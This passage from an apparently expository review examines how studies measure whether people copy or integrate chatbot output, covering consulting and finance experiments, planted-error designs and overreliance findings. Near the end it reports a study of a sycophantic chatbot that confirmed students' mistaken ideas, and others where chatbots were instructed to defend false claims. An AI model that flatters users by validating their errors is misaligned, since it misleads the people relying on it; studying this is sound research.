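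Dell'Acqua and colleagues use "integration" differently, to describe how closely a person and the AI work together. They call consultants who divided the work between themselves and the AI "centaurs", and those who involved the AI at every step "cyborgs". A cyborg might challenge every response or paste the last one unchanged, so a person can integrate AI in this sense and still copy its output.

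### Planted errors

Similarity scores don't measure whether the copied material was correct. Researchers can test this by planting errors in the chatbot's output. Liu and colleagues put 11 errors into a chatbot's summary of a 700-word article and 20 into its advice for a trip to Copenhagen. A participant's overreliance score was the share of planted errors that appeared in their final text. The participants' itineraries varied so much that the researchers used GPT-4 to look for the errors in them.

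In the survival quiz, participants ranked 15 items, once with the chatbot and once without it. There were no separate errors to count, so the researchers measured how much further each person's ranking was from the expert ranking with the chatbot than without it. They then rescaled the results so that the lowest score in the group was 0 and the highest was 1. The person who scored 0 was therefore the one the false ranking harmed least, but may still have followed some of it.

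A simple count also ignores how many of the false claims a person covered. Suppose one participant writes a short summary that covers only five of the 11 altered facts and gets all five wrong. Another covers all 11, corrects six and passes on five. Both score 5/11, or about 0.45, although the first caught none of the errors and the second caught more than half. The count also leaves out correct claims that people spoil or delete, so it gives some indication of *d*, the chance of fixing a wrong claim, but none of *b*, the chance of spoiling a right one. A participant who distrusted everything and cut half the true facts could still get an excellent score.

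Liu and colleagues add that outcomes alone cannot show whether people relied on the chatbot reasonably or complied blindly. Their participants had 15 minutes per task, and some may have skipped checks to save time. The researchers also chose what kind of errors to plant and told the chatbot to defend them. They checked beforehand that the errors seemed natural, but a chatbot's own mistakes may be easier or harder to spot. The share of errors people pass on is therefore specific to the errors in the study.

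### Coding chat logs

Researchers can also read people's requests to the chatbot. Jelson and colleagues sorted their students' 313 messages mainly into four groups: planning, turning ideas into text, reviewing, and "all", which meant asking ChatGPT to write a paragraph or more without saying what should go in it. Sorting messages this way can distinguish a student who wants the spelling checked from one who wants the essay written, even if both paste the reply.

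However, students who make similar requests may use the responses differently. Three students asked for examples of automation. One used nothing from the reply, another mentioned its examples in passing, and the third developed one into a whole paragraph. Another 15 students made mostly "all" requests, but according to the keystroke log, only six of them typed nothing themselves. It would have been wrong to count all 15 as wholesale copyists, because some added their own writing, revised the generated essay, or dropped it and wrote their own. The log also showed that four students in other groups typed nothing, and the request codes alone would have missed their copying.

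Dell'Acqua and colleagues found signs of closer scrutiny in some of their consultants' chats, including requests that the AI check its work, explain its logic or reconsider an answer. These requests look like integration but, like the follow-up questions in the survival quiz, they only consult the same source again. Checks made elsewhere don't appear in the chat. Carla found the right staffing cost in the library's accounts, so her chat log might contain only a single request for a memo, just like Ana's.

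### Self-report

Researchers can learn about such checks by asking people what they did. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* presents a 20-item questionnaire, tested on 382 undergraduates at one American university. Its scales include "dependent" reliance, in which students hand over even their ideas and arguments, and "critical evaluation" of the AI's output. Answers on these two scales were distinct enough to measure separately. A questionnaire can cover a whole term's work and doesn't require access to anyone's files. The evidence for this one comes from the survey itself and interviews with 14 students, so it shows that the answers form consistent patterns, but not that they match what students do.

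Memory is a serious problem, particularly for people who integrate. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to think of short solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then write a sentence about each. People did each step with a chatbot for some problems and alone for others. A week later, they saw their sentences mixed with unfamiliar ones and had to say where each idea and sentence had come from.

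Participants remembered sources best when they had both come up with the idea and written the sentence themselves. When the idea came from the chatbot and they wrote the sentence, their odds of correctly naming the idea's source were 95% lower. When the idea was theirs and the chatbot wrote the sentence, the odds were 86% lower. For someone who would otherwise be right 95% of the time (odds of 19 to 1), a 95% reduction in the odds leaves 0.95 to 1, or slightly less than an even chance. Using the chatbot for both the idea and the sentence reduced accuracy less than using it for only one. Participants also overestimated their accuracy, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

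This suggests that a questionnaire sent a week later would be least reliable for work that mixes a person's ideas with a chatbot's, which is the work a study of integration most needs to identify. Asking straight away reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Liu and colleagues asked participants after each task how they had made their decisions, and found some of the answers vague. In pilot tests they also asked participants to think aloud, but unsupervised participants stopped talking, and supervision made the task more demanding.

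People may also be poor judges of their own skill with AI. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of tests and questionnaires, found almost no correlation (0.055) between people's ratings of their own abilities and their scores on objective tests. The estimate combines just three results from one research programme, and it concerns knowledge of AI rather than copying. Still, it is a reason not to treat people's claims that they always check the output as evidence that they do.

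### Combining the measures

Studies can avoid some of these mistakes by using more than one measure, as Liu and colleagues did with keystroke logs and planted errors. In the library example, an edit-distance score would separate Ana, who changed nothing, from Ben, who reworded the text. Checking the staffing cost would separate Carla, who corrected it, from both of them.

| Measure | What researchers observe | What they infer | Typical misclassification |
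|---|---|---|---|
| Paste log | Words pasted, typed and deleted | How much of the work the chatbot wrote | A student who pastes back their own proofread essay counts as a copyist |
| Keystroke timing | Sudden large insertions and pauses | Whether someone pasted the work wholesale | A paste from the writer's own draft looks like copying, while slow retyping looks like writing |
| Retainment | Character edits between an answer and its closest response | Verbatim copying | A careful prompter scores high, and an uncritical paraphraser scores low |
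| Semantic similarity | Closeness in meaning to the chatbot's text | The chatbot's influence on the content | Two people who independently reach the same obvious answer look like borrower and source |
| Composite usage score | Shared meaning, words and numbers | How much chatbot content the work contains | Figures that the person gave the chatbot count as the chatbot's |
| Planted errors | False claims in the finished work | Overreliance | A person who left out the topic counts as having caught the error |
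| Coded chat log | What the person asked for | The role they gave the chatbot | A person who requests a full essay for ideas counts as having delegated the writing |
| Self-report | What people say they did | Habits, reasons and checks made elsewhere | A person who forgets where an idea came from reports it as their own |

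## Experiments on professional work that recorded how much was copied

Management consultants who kept more of GPT-4's text in a product-development exercise got higher grades. Finance freelancers who used more of ChatGPT's material in a company valuation tended to get higher grades too. Both results come from realistic work by people with relevant jobs. But the participants chose how much to keep, so it is unclear whether keeping less would have raised or lowered their grades.

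### The consulting experiment

Dell'Acqua and colleagues released a working paper on their experiment at Boston Consulting Group in September 2023, and the journal *Organization Science* published a revised version in March 2026. The experiment involved 758 consultants, about 7% of the firm's non-managerial consulting staff. The researchers randomly assigned 385 of them to develop a new shoe and 373 to analyse a business case. Everyone first did a similar task without AI, which gave the researchers a measure of each person's ability.

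For the main task, the researchers randomly divided the consultants again. Some worked without AI, some had a chat tool that ran GPT-4 as of the end of April 2023, and some had the same tool plus an overview of how to prompt it well, with videos and documents. The tool recorded every prompt and reply. Of the consultants who had it, 97.6% used it at least once.

The consultants had reasons to do well but no reward for working fast. Those who made an honest effort earned a recognition that affected their annual bonuses, except that the bottom 5% lost it. Supervisors learned who was in the top 20%. In the shoe exercise, the system kept consultants on the task for the full 90 minutes, so a wish to leave early is a poor explanation for the heavy copying that the researchers found there.

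| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shoe exercise** | | | |
| Average grade (1 to 10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Share of questions completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes to reach the last question | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| **Business case** | | | |
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Coherence of the memo (1 to 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |

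### Eighteen questions that suited GPT-4

The shoe exercise had 18 questions. Consultants proposed at least ten ideas for a shoe aimed at a neglected market or sport, chose the best, described a prototype, divided the market into segments, and wrote slogans, a 500-word memo and a press release. The researchers had tested the questions to confirm that GPT-4 could produce useful answers from simple prompts. Three business-school students graded each answer for creativity, analysis, writing or persuasiveness, depending on the question.

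Grades were 29.9% higher with GPT-4 alone than without it, and 33.9% higher with GPT-4 and the overview than with neither. Many accounts of the experiment give a gain of more than 40%. That figure comes from the working paper, for which two people graded each answer instead of three. Because the researchers assigned access at random, the gain is good evidence that having GPT-4 improved the work.

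The result also holds with other graders. Specialists in shoe design, who did not know which answers involved AI, gave grades 36% and 39% higher to the two groups that had it. When GPT-4 graded the answers, the gains were only 17% and 19%, partly because it graded the unaided answers more generously. The result barely changed when Dell'Acqua and colleagues adjusted for the number of spelling and grammar mistakes, so fewer mistakes do not explain it.

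However, graders mainly judged how creative, well argued or well written an answer was, because no question had a single correct answer. Fluent text from GPT-4 is likely to score well by these criteria, even if the person submitting it has not examined it closely.

### A case built to mislead the model

The business case did have a right answer. Consultants had up to an hour to write a memo to the head of Kleding, a fictional company with one brand each for men, women and children. The memo had to say which brand the company should invest in to increase revenue, and suggest ways to improve that brand. Consultants received notes from interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet of financial data. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interviews pointed to a different conclusion. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would give the wrong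 answer if someone simply gave it the instructions and the files.

Without AI, 84.5% of consultants recommended the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those given GPT-4 and 60% of those given GPT-4 and the overview. The lower accuracy with the overview is the opposite of what one would hope for from training, although the difference between the two AI groups is less certain than the difference between either group and the one without AI. The overview included advice on using the tool effectively, and the consultants who received it also finished the case fastest.

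Most consultants with GPT-4 still got the case right. Since the model's own answer to a simple prompt was wrong, these consultants must have done some of the analysis themselves, guided the model to a better answer, or overruled it. As a group, consultants with GPT-4 did much better than if they had all pasted the files into it and copied its conclusion, but worse than colleagues without it. Under the break-even model, GPT-4's accuracy on this question was so low that almost any correction would help, but too many consultants did not make one.

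Dell'Acqua and colleagues' measure of copied text, retainment, covers only the shoe exercise, so it does not show whether wrong memos on the case contained more of GPT-4's wording than right ones. In the working paper, they write that professionals who did badly with AI tended to adopt its output blindly and question it less. But a consultant could have taken the wrong brand from GPT-4 and still written every sentence of the memo unaided.

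### Wrong memos that read better

Other graders, who did not know the right answer, scored the case memos for how clear, coherent and persuasive they were. Memos written with GPT-4 scored higher on average, by 1.05 points without the overview and 1.47 with it.

The advantage also appeared among the 105 consultants who chose the wrong brand. Those who worked without AI averaged 5.3 for coherence, and those with GPT-4 scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher after adjusting for earlier performance and other differences. That puts a typical wrong memo written with AI at roughly 7 out of 10, while correct memos written without AI averaged 5.95. A reader who judged the memos by how well they were argued, without checking the interviews, would often have preferred a wrong memo written with AI to a correct one written without it.

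Some of the gap in coherence between wrong memos written with and without AI may reflect who made the mistake rather than GPT-4's effect on the prose. Only about 20 consultants got the case wrong without AI, against about 85 with it. The 20 may have been weaker than average, since most of the others without AI found the answer, whereas the 85 probably included many who would have been right on their own. The higher scores for all memos written with AI do not have this problem, because they come from comparing whole groups that the researchers had assigned at random.

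The case is also a single task, as Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge, and they chose it because the model failed at it. It shows that skilled people can do worse with a chatbot on familiar work, but not how often this happens. They call the boundary between what a model does well and badly a "jagged frontier", because tasks that seem equally hard to people can fall on opposite sides of it. They add that a task may move to the other side when a better model appears. Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4, so a current one might solve the Kleding case and fail on something that looks easier.

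They attribute the errors to consultants' difficulty in telling which side of the frontier a task was on. The consultants knew this kind of work well and did not need AI to do it. Good results on neighbouring tasks may make such errors more likely, because they give people a reason to trust the model just before it fails. The experiment did not test this directly, since nobody did both the shoe exercise and the case. A direct test would have the same person move from tasks the model does well to one it does badly, as people do in an ordinary working day.

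### Consultants who kept more text scored higher

Retainment in the shoe exercise was most often about 0.87, and it was even higher among consultants who had received the overview. Although they were highly trained and working for recognition and a bonus, the consultants mostly submitted what GPT-4 wrote with few changes.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues then compared each consultant's average retainment with their average grade and fitted a straight line:

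predicted grade ≈ 7.55 + 1.21 × retainment

On this line, a consultant with a retainment of 0.5 would score about 8.16, and one with 0.87 would score about 8.60. The gap of 0.45 points is modest on a ten-point scale, but the researchers found the relationship highly significant, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

The line probably uses grades from GPT-4, not from people. Human graders gave the two AI groups averages of about 5.7 and 5.8 in the working paper, well below 7.55, the lowest grade the line can predict. GPT-4 gave the same groups about 8.4 and 8.6, which fits the line closely. If this inference is right, part of the slope could come from GPT-4 favouring text that resembles its own. Human graders also preferred the work of consultants who had AI, which shows that access to GPT-4 helped, but not that keeping more of its wording did.

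The version published in 2026 omits the retainment analysis, so the finding that heavy copying went with higher grades appears only in the working paper. The gains from access to GPT-4 and the losses on the Kleding case appear in both versions.

### Why the correlation does not show that copying helps

People are more likely to keep a draft that is already good. This alone can produce a link between copying and high grades, even when every edit improves the work. Suppose a consultant gets two drafts from GPT-4 and treats them differently:

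| Grade of GPT-4's draft | What the consultant does | Retainment | Final grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Submits it unchanged | 1.0 | 8 |
| 6 | Rewrites much of it | 0.4 | 7 |

The answer with the higher retainment has the higher grade. A line through the two points has a slope of 1.67, which is steeper than the one the researchers found. But the only draft that the consultant edited improved by a point. Copying both drafts would have lowered the average grade from 7.5 to 7, yet someone who saw only the last two columns would advise this consultant to copy more.

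The researchers' analysis compares people rather than single answers, but the same thing can happen between people. Consultants who wrote better prompts would have received better drafts, and so had less reason to change them. The overview may have worked this way, since it raised both retainment and grades. Consultants who received it also took about four minutes longer to reach the last question than those who had GPT-4 alone, though that difference could be due to chance. They may have spent the time asking for better drafts. If they retained more simply because they trusted GPT-4 more, something else in the overview must have raised their grades.

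Retainment also does not distinguish editing GPT-4's output from not using the tool. If a consultant wrote some answers without consulting GPT-4, those answers would have little in common with its responses and would score low for retainment, even though there was no draft to edit. The slope would then partly measure the benefit of using GPT-4 at all. By GPT-4's grading, access to the tool raised the average score from 7.2 to about 8.5, and the fitted line rises from 7.55 at zero retainment to 8.76 at complete retainment. This is roughly what one would expect if the answers with low retainment were largely the consultants' own writing and those with high retainment were largely GPT-4's. The match does not prove that explanation, but a slope of 1.21 could arise this way even if editing did no harm.

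Consultants' skill could distort the relationship between copying and quality in either direction. In the working paper, consultants in the bottom half on the first task improved by 43% when they had GPT-4 for the second, and those in the top half by 17%. Part of this difference is probably due to chance, because people selected for a low score on one test tend to score higher on the next. But stronger consultants would also gain less if their own writing was already close to GPT-4's. If they edited more, their skill would raise the grades of heavily edited work and hide some of the benefit of copying. If they instead got better drafts from GPT-4 and kept them, their skill would make copying look more useful than it was.

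Other research does not settle which is more likely. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that Noy and Zhang (2023), who studied college-educated professionals mainly on writing tasks, also found larger gains for weaker performers. Choi and Schwarcz found that students at the bottom gained greatly from using AI on law school exams, while those at the top did worse with it. Otis and colleagues found the reverse among small-business owners in Kenya. Strong performers benefited from AI-generated advice, and weak ones tended to do worse when they followed it. Whether a skilled person should change more or less of what a chatbot writes may depend on the work.

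The time limit also matters. Consultants had 90 minutes for 18 questions, an average of five minutes each. Someone who spent 15 minutes rewriting one answer had less time for the other 17, so their average score could fall even if the rewritten answer was excellent. With a looser deadline, the same rewriting might have raised their average.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues are careful about most of this. They call the idea that less human intervention gives better results a "cursory" reading, and suggest that future work account for prompting. The logs would have allowed a more direct test of whether each consultant's changes helped. Graders could have scored both the closest GPT-4 response and the final answer, without knowing which was which, and the difference between the two grades would have shown the effect of the changes.

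### What a high score can hide

Some of the consultants' chats on the Kleding case show how much work a person can do before pasting text from GPT-4. In the working paper, the researchers examined how the 244 consultants who had GPT-4 for the case worked with it. One consultant chose a brand based on their own analysis and gathered supporting facts before asking GPT-4 to write a memo to the head of the company. They told it which brand to recommend and why.

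If this consultant had pasted the resulting memo unchanged, GPT-4 would have written nearly every word, even though the recommendation did not come from GPT-4. Someone who asked GPT-4 to solve the case and pasted its answer could have the same retainment but give the opposite advice.

The consultant who chose the brand alone was one of the "centaurs", who divided the job with GPT-4. Other centaurs asked GPT-4 for general information about the problem, or for a method they then applied themselves. "Cyborgs" used the model at every step. They asked it to play a consultant, gave it examples of correct answers, split the task into smaller pieces, added data and asked it to redo the analysis, or pointed out contradictions in its answers. The same person could be a centaur on one part of the case and a cyborg on another.

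The working paper does not report how well each of these practices worked. It says only that some were presumably better than others, and that people's skill, experience with AI and view of it may influence which they use. In separate qualitative work, Randazzo and colleagues (2025) developed a fuller typology of how people in such jobs collaborate with AI.

The distinction suggests why copying could help in one exercise and hurt in the other. In the shoe exercise, GPT-4 produced good ideas and good prose, so consultants could use both. On the case, its prose was good but its conclusion was wrong, so consultants who used only the prose would have gained coherence without losing correctness. The averages fit this account, since coherence rose and correctness fell among consultants with AI, but the researchers have not reported how many used only the prose.

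### Better ideas that were more alike

Individual grades don't measure what the consultants produced as a group, so the working paper also compares their answers to the opening question of the shoe exercise, which required at least ten ideas. The researchers used semantic similarity to measure how close each person's ideas were, on average, to those of everyone else in the same condition.

Consultants who had GPT-4 produced ideas that were more alike than those of consultants without it. The researchers also put the question to ChatGPT in 100 separate sessions and treated each reply as if a person had submitted it. These unedited replies were the most alike.

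This is a loss even though the ideas produced with AI were better individually. If a shoe company asks ten people for ten ideas each and none overlap, it has 100 to choose from. If every list shares the same five ideas and the other five are unique to each list, it has only 55. Each list may deserve a higher grade than before, and none of the ten people would notice the loss of variety.

The order of the three groups makes it plausible that people restored some variety to GPT-4's suggestions. They could have rewritten ideas, added their own, or just worded their prompts in different ways, whereas the 100 sessions all began with the same question. The analysis does not separate these possibilities or report whether the consultants who copied most also had the most ordinary ideas.

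The loss of variety would matter little in some settings. A company that needs one decent press release has no use for ten different ones. A company that wants a single outstanding idea cares about the best idea rather than the average, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that the best ideas may not have become more alike even if the full lists did. They suggest that firms could keep more variety by using several models or having some people work without AI. All the consultants in their experiment used the same version of the same model with the same settings, which probably made their ideas overlap more than they would in an office where people choose their own tools.

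They also raise the possibility that work done without AI might come to stand out in fields where most people use it. A grant proposal written without AI, for example, could be less polished and still succeed because it differs from the rest. If so, the value of copying would depend partly on how many other people copy, and an experiment that grades each answer on its own cannot measure that.

In the later version of the study, people with training in shoe design judged the ideas one at a time for creativity. They graded the ideas from the two AI groups 11.7% and 14% higher than the unaided ones, much smaller gains than for the exercise as a whole. They did not grade how different the ideas were from one another.

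### Valuing a company with ChatGPT

The tyre-company valuation, which 34 freelancers did with ChatGPT's help, is a useful second test because it takes longer than the short, separate questions of the shoe exercise, and each step depends on earlier ones. A wrong assumption about growth, for example, can affect the final price. Seven graders, who averaged nearly 17 years in finance and accounting, scored the small tasks that made up each report. The researchers had invented the company's accounts, so ChatGPT could not have seen them in training.

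*Evaluations at Work* compared the grade for each part of a report with the composite score for ChatGPT content, which counts both pasted and paraphrased material. *Precision Proactivity* (Lepine, Kim and colleagues, 2025) later made a similar comparison.

In the earlier of the two papers, tasks that a freelancer had discussed with ChatGPT had 1.66 times the odds of a higher grade compared with tasks they had not discussed. After Lepine and colleagues controlled for the amount of ChatGPT content, discussing a task no longer made a clear difference. Each additional unit on the content score multiplied the odds of a higher grade by 1.34, which would raise a 50% chance to about 57%. A unit of this score has no everyday meaning, so the direction of the result is more informative than its size.

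The benefit varied widely between people. Among tasks that freelancers had discussed with ChatGPT, each additional unit of ChatGPT content multiplied the odds of a higher grade by 1.65 for a typical person. The multiplier was 0.82 for someone one standard deviation below average, meaning that more content went with lower grades, and 3.32 for someone one standard deviation above. If these effects follow a bell curve, as the statistical model assumes, more ChatGPT content went with worse work for roughly a quarter of the freelancers.

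Lepine and colleagues attribute the variation to people's strategies. They suggest that two people could use the same amount of content and get very different grades because one paraphrases and integrates it while the other only copies. This explanation is reasonable and the most relevant to the choice between copying and integrating, but the analysis does not test it because their score does not distinguish between these two people. The variation may also come from differences in the quality of the replies the freelancers received, or in which tasks they gave to ChatGPT.

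The valuation has one advantage over the retainment analysis, which is that each freelancer completed dozens of tasks and the statistical model allows for some people doing better work than others overall. The link is therefore less likely to come from generally strong analysts also happening to use a lot of ChatGPT content. But ChatGPT presumably handled some tasks better than others, and freelancers would have had good reason to use more of its material on those, so, as with the consultants, good output could have caused the heavy use.

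### Replies that wandered off the task

Grades were lower where ChatGPT's replies were scattered. For example, a freelancer might ask how to choose a discount rate and get a reply that also covers comparable companies and the layout of the final report. *Precision Proactivity*, which Lepine and colleagues revised in March 2026, treats the effort of sorting through such a reply as "extraneous load". The researchers estimated this load from the chats, by measuring how far the replies strayed from the tasks the user had raised, rather than by asking people how hard they were working. They call the result a proxy for mental effort.

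More use of ChatGPT's content was still associated with better work, with a coefficient of about 0.32 to 0.35. Extraneous load was associated with worse work, with a coefficient of about −0.47 to −0.49, roughly three times as large as the coefficient for task difficulty. The strongest predictor of a decline was ChatGPT switching to a different task unprompted. Once a conversation became scattered, it tended to stay that way.

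The evidence that scattered replies made ChatGPT's content less useful is weak. The earlier paper found some signs that the link between content and quality was stronger when replies were less coherent, but the 2026 revision found no reliable dependence on coherence. Using more content seems to have been associated with higher quality, and scattered replies seem to have had a separate association with lower quality. A freelancer who used a lot of material from a rambling conversation could therefore produce work no better than that of a freelancer who used a little from a focused one.

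Familiarity with the material may matter too. The earlier paper estimated which parts of the valuation a freelancer had already dealt with in the chat, then measured how far each new task was from those parts in the researchers' breakdown of the job. Each additional step away was associated with about 21% lower odds of a higher grade. People may find it harder to judge and use information about something they have not yet thought about. When the researchers accounted for this distance, the differences between people in how much they gained from ChatGPT's content shrank considerably. But they could calculate it for only 498 of the 920 tasks in that analysis, so the smaller sample may explain some of the change.

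Less experienced professionals gained more from each unit of ChatGPT content, but also lost more when its replies were scattered. More experienced professionals increased their use of its content more when the load was high, although they gained less from it. Lepine and colleagues suggest that expertise may help people choose what to use from a confusing reply.

The researchers also could not see some of the work. In interviews afterwards, some freelancers said they had used a separate spreadsheet for the parts of the valuation they did not feel comfortable giving to ChatGPT. Their decisions about what to keep from the chatbot may have affected the quality of the report as much as the text they took from it, but the chats did not record those decisions.

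## Experiments in which the chatbot was wrong

The business case that misled GPT-4 was a single question, and nobody measured how much of the wrong memos came from the model. In other experiments, researchers arranged for a chatbot to give many wrong answers and counted how many appeared in people's final answers. People accepted most of them, although they would have made some of the same mistakes without the chatbot.

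The researchers produced the errors in different ways. Liu and colleagues wrote false claims into the instructions of a GPT-4 chatbot, so that all participants saw the same errors. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, had GPT-4o give the right answer to some puzzles and a tempting wrong answer to others. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched people use ordinary ChatGPT on questions it sometimes got wrong, then prepared right and wrong replies for a larger experiment. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, built a chatbot that agreed with its users' mistakes.

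These designs make errors easy to count because the researchers know where the errors are. They also make errors far more common than in most ordinary use. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, as were the prepared replies in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The results are therefore better evidence of how people respond to an error than of how much harm a typical chatbot causes.

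### How often people followed a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave used seven puzzles in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could open a chatbot beside each puzzle. The chatbot gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

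People opened the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. But the results alone don't show how carefully people scrutinized the chatbot's answers. Each answer was a number, so the experiment measured overreliance rather than verbatim copying.

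The figure of 79.8% also overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because many would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, including puzzles on which they never opened it. Wrong answers thus lowered accuracy by 14.3 points compared with working alone. People opened the chatbot and accepted a wrong answer on about 42% of the puzzles where it was set to be wrong (0.528 × 0.798). If the wrong answers affected only those who opened it, people working alone would have avoided about a third of these errors (14.3 / 42).

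Even this unreliable chatbot raised average accuracy slightly, to about 51%. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, a chatbot would have to be wrong on almost two-thirds of these puzzles before people did better without it. People with access were also more confident, averaging 77% compared with 65.3% for those who worked alone. Their confidence did not clearly fall as they saw more wrong answers.

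Kim and colleagues found a similar rate of acceptance without planting any errors. They asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each, such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. Participants could ask unlimited follow-up questions and open any sources ChatGPT gave, but could not search the web themselves.

ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and people's final answers agreed with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13 cases, and people's final answers agreed with it in nine of those. In the remaining case it gave no answer. People who followed a wrong answer rated their confidence at 6.15 out of 7 on average, about the same as those who followed a right one.

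These people may have done better than if they had copied every first answer, even though they accepted nine of the 13 wrong ones. They spoiled one right answer in 34 (*b* = 0.03) and fixed at most four wrong ones in 13 (*d* = 0.31), which puts the break-even point at about 91%. ChatGPT was right in only 72% of the cases where it answered. If all four departures were correct, people finished with 37 right answers out of 47, against 34 from copying. The numbers are tiny, and some of the improvement may have come from ChatGPT, which sometimes changed its own answer during a conversation. Still, judging for oneself can give better results than copying even when people accept most errors, provided that they rarely reject a correct answer.

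Liu and colleagues' survival quiz shows what can happen when people have to use a chatbot that is wrong. Participants ranked survival items for the moon and for a desert. For the moon, experts put oxygen first and matches last, while the chatbot put oxygen eighth and matches third. In a pilot test, 54 people placed oxygen third on average, so common sense was a better guide than the chatbot. In both settings, participants' rankings were further from the experts' with the chatbot than without it.

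The researchers had told participants to complete the tasks with the chatbot, and warned them that they might be paid less if they did not take the experiment seriously. The researchers had also adjusted the tasks so that people would need help to finish in time. Some participants may therefore have followed the chatbot because they thought they were supposed to.

### Did pasting spread the errors?

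Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to find out which actions were associated with passing on errors. Participants had the task on one half of the screen and the chatbot on the other, while a browser extension recorded their clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. After removing incomplete records, the researchers had 62 logs for the quiz, 70 for the article summary and 60 for the trip plan.

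The researchers cut each log into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds, with a new window starting every second. A neural network turned each window into a list of 64 numbers, so that windows with similar actions got similar lists, and an algorithm grouped similar lists into clusters. They gave each window its participant's overreliance score for the whole task. To check that a cluster was more than a coincidence, they compared its scores with those of similar windows in data they had held back. Of 154 clusters, 54 passed, and 18 of these had clearly high or low overreliance. They read the most typical sequences in each cluster and described five patterns.

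| Pattern | Task | High overreliance | Low overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasting | Trip plan | Five or six copy-and-paste actions in a minute, often of whole paragraphs | One to three, sometimes followed by edits |
| Reading first | Summary and trip plan | Not found | Scrolling through the task page at the start |
| Looking back at the chatbot | Quiz | Three or four switches between chatbot and quiz in ten seconds | One look at the chatbot's answer, then several rankings in a row |
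| Editing | Summary | Fast scrolling to an obvious place, then a long copy or paste | Careful clicks, typing and deleting |
| Hesitating | Quiz | A long pause, then typing and deleting in the chat | Not found |

Reading first was the only pattern that appeared in more than one task, so there is little evidence that the other four are general signs of overreliance. Some groups were also small. Only seven people showed the high-overreliance version of looking back at the chatbot, compared with 32 or 36 who showed the pasting pattern (Liu and colleagues give both figures).

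The link between pasting and errors in the trip plan is partly a result of how the plan is scored, because people cannot pass on errors about details they leave out. A participant who pastes a paragraph about a museum passes on the false admission price in it, while one who types only the museum's name does not, even if neither checked anything.

The score also ignores the correct facts that people paste. If a chatbot gives 20 facts about Copenhagen and one is false, someone who pastes all 20 gets the worst possible score because they passed on the only error, even though the other 19 facts are right. In ordinary use, where most of the output may be right, pasting everything could produce a good itinerary with one mistake.

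A 15-minute log can yield more than 800 overlapping one-minute windows, all from the same person and with the same score. The tests that Liu and colleagues describe appear to compare windows rather than people, which would make differences between groups look more reliable than they are. Participants also chose how to work, so those who pasted more may simply have cared less about the task.

Participants' descriptions of their methods bear more directly on the difference between copying and integration. Several people with high overreliance on the article summary had given the chatbot the whole article, skimmed its summary and used it unchanged. Among those with low overreliance, one had adjusted the chatbot's summary to fit their own understanding of the article, and others had written most of the summary themselves and added some of the chatbot's sentences. These accounts suggest that integration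 helped, especially because everyone had the article and could check the summary against it. But they are a few selected comments, and the researchers did not compare the quality of summaries written in these ways. A summary without planted errors could still be badly written or miss the main point.

Liu and colleagues suggest that software could highlight names and numbers when someone pastes them, to remind the person to check them. They did not test this, but it would draw attention to the details most likely to be wrong without discouraging people from using the rest.

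### When doubts did not help

Some people who accepted Liu and colleagues' false ranking had first noticed something was wrong. One asked the chatbot why salt tablets were useful, and another pointed out that there is no air on the moon. A third wrote that they had discussed their disagreement with the chatbot and "it convinced me."

Unlike Liu and colleagues, Kim and colleagues did not instruct their chatbot, ChatGPT, to defend its errors, but follow-up questions did little in their experiment either. After answering their three questions, participants went through them again and had to use follow-up prompts. For example, they could ask for a step-by-step explanation or tell ChatGPT that it was wrong and should try again. In 44 of 47 cases, they ended with the same answer as before. In the other three, they changed a wrong answer to a right one, but in two of those ChatGPT had given the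 right answer the second time.

Few answers changed, but confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Some people said they felt more confident because ChatGPT had repeated its answer, which is not an independent check.

Follow-up questions were more useful when they exposed a contradiction. One participant had to say whether Tesla launched its first car before or after Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT first dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant noticed, checked the separate facts over three more exchanges and reached the right answer. Another participant corrected a wrong assumption about the size of a Go board by opening a source. Across both rounds of questions, participants answered correctly 11 times when ChatGPT had given a wrong answer, and in seven of those cases they had checked a source.

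#### A chatbot that agrees with your mistakes

A follow-up question is even less useful as a check if the chatbot tends to confirm what the user already believes, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*. Bo and colleagues tested its effect on 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning but were not experts. Each student had 10 to 15 minutes to improve each of two programs that trained a model to sort data into two classes. Each program contained four deliberate mistakes. One chatbot was set up to validate a student's mistaken ideas, while the other usually corrected them. Each student used a different chatbot for each program, without knowing how the two differed.

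Before opening the chatbot, students wrote down what they thought was wrong with the program, and the researchers encouraged them to start from these ideas. Bo and colleagues then scored the repaired programs from 0% (no improvement) to 100% (the result of fixing all four mistakes). Students averaged 49% with the chatbot that corrected them and 5% with the one that agreed with them. The 5% was too small to distinguish from no improvement.

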